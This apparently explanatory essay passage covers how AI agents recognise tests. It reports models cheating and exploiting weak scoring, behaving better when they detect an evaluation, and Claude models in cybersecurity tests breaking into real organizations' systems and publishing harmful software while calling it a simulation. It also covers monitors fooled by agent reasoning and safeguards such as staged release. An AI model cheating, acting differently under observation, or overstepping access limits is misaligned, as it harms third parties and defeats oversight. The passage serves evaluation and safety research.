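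A small experiment with newer Claude models seems at first to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with an obvious way to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

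The two results may be consistent, because peralice's line also hints at what the test measures, which makes it closer to stating the test's purpose than to just saying that this is an evaluation. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

Still, Fable 5.2's results in peralice's wider benchmark fit the idea that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it cheated on a task that had real flaws and was not designed as a trap. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, and differs mainly in how often it falls for obvious traps. A customer might conclude from the benchmark average that Fable 5.2 is three times as honest as Opus 5.5.

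An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual if it guesses that somebody is checking its honesty, or worse if it decides that nothing around it is real and so expects its actions to do no harm.

### Mistaking real systems for simulated ones

The second of these problems affected real organizations in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

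In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software, and the model entered one firm's live database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. When the firms' scanners responded, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

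Anthropic first attributed the incidents largely to operational failures and to the models' belief that their targets were part of the exercise, but its researchers changed their minds after a closer look. They showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information the model had received, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way.

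The researchers also stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881 and to near zero by the time the model published the software, even though the evidence for real effects had been getting stronger.

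In another experiment, researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real. At one decision point, the model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the edits. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

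The model's recent actions also affected whether it stopped. A reminder to stay within the task made it stop in 90% of runs when it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. This resembles how errors build up in the simulation lemma, because an early misjudgement shapes everything after it.

In one of the other three cases, an internal research model tested whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It eventually noticed its mistake and stopped, but when researchers reran that moment, it stopped only about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated and mostly treated outside machines as part of the exercise. Recognizing more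 reliably what was real would probably have helped in the first two cases, but much less in the others.

Most of these experiments concern a handful of records, and other language models graded many of the answers. The experiments can't settle what Mythos 5 "believed", and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how to interpret some of the evidence. It is clearer that the model kept acting despite strong evidence that it could do real harm, so its statement that everything was simulated did not serve as a safeguard.

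Anthropic suggests that training may be part of the reason models conclude they are in a simulation. Many training environments are simulations, so this conclusion is usually right in training, and a model may come to assume it whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts, such as using a colleague's payment card, on the grounds that it was in a simulation. This became less common as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged it consistently.

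In a separate incident during UK AISI's testing of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately connected this model to the internet, as was their normal practice at the time.

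### What the tests before release had missed

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic tested its behaviour and judged it "roughly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, the company built a simulated exercise with similar conditions, including a task with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 39% for Opus 4.8. The earlier tests had missed this large difference because none of them combined such a task with mixed signs of whether the situation was real, so running them more times would not have helped.

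Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, which looks like a clear improvement. The figures are hard to apply to real work, however, because both models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. A simulation can show how an agent behaves in a world it considers real only if the agent finds the simulation convincing, and agents become harder to convince as their judgement improves.

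Changes in training seem to help. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 partway through training and added more exercises, including some in which the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting this. Researchers scored how far the model bent its reasoning to justify what it wanted to do, from 1 (best) to 10. The median was 2 for this copy and 4 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

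### Real usage, staged release and deployment records

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to build it from records of real work. With users' permission and their personal details removed, a developer can take a record of an earlier agent's task, stop it just before an important decision, and let the new model continue. The customer's odd spelling and half-finished files are real, so the model has fewer clues that it is in a test. But once the new model does something the old one did not, the developer has to simulate the replies. Old records also contain few tasks that only the new model is capable enough to attempt.

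OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to directly track the gap between how models behave in tests and in real use. Tracking this gap is more useful than just trying to keep models from recognizing tests, because it measures the gap whatever its cause.

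Staged release limits the harm while developers learn how large that error is. Project Vend did this on a small scale with an office shop, where even the worst month's losses were small and most customers were colleagues. A company could likewise let an agent draft refunds for a person to approve, then let it issue small refunds alone, and raise the limit only if the records show that its decisions are still sound. The payment system should enforce the limit rather than relying on the agent to follow it.

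The cybersecurity tests now have stronger limits of this kind. UK AISI paused its most dangerous tests after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's tighter internet controls, live monitoring and review of how it designs the tests. Anthropic has added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the boundary of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

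Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 record, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Deployment records can also show whether a forecast was right, if the developer writes the forecast down before release. If simulated tests predict one wrongful refund per 1,000 conversations, the company should find about 10 in the first 10,000 real conversations. If it finds 20 or more, the forecast was almost certainly too low, because a correct forecast would lead to that many only about 0.3% of the time.

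The number of incidents found depends on how thorough the search is. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test records and missed the fourth incident, partly because it did not include the relevant set of records. A later scan of about 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If a company's monitor catches half of all wrongful refunds and finds 10, the company has had about 20. The company can estimate the share its monitor catches by planting known failures among the records and counting how many the monitor flags.
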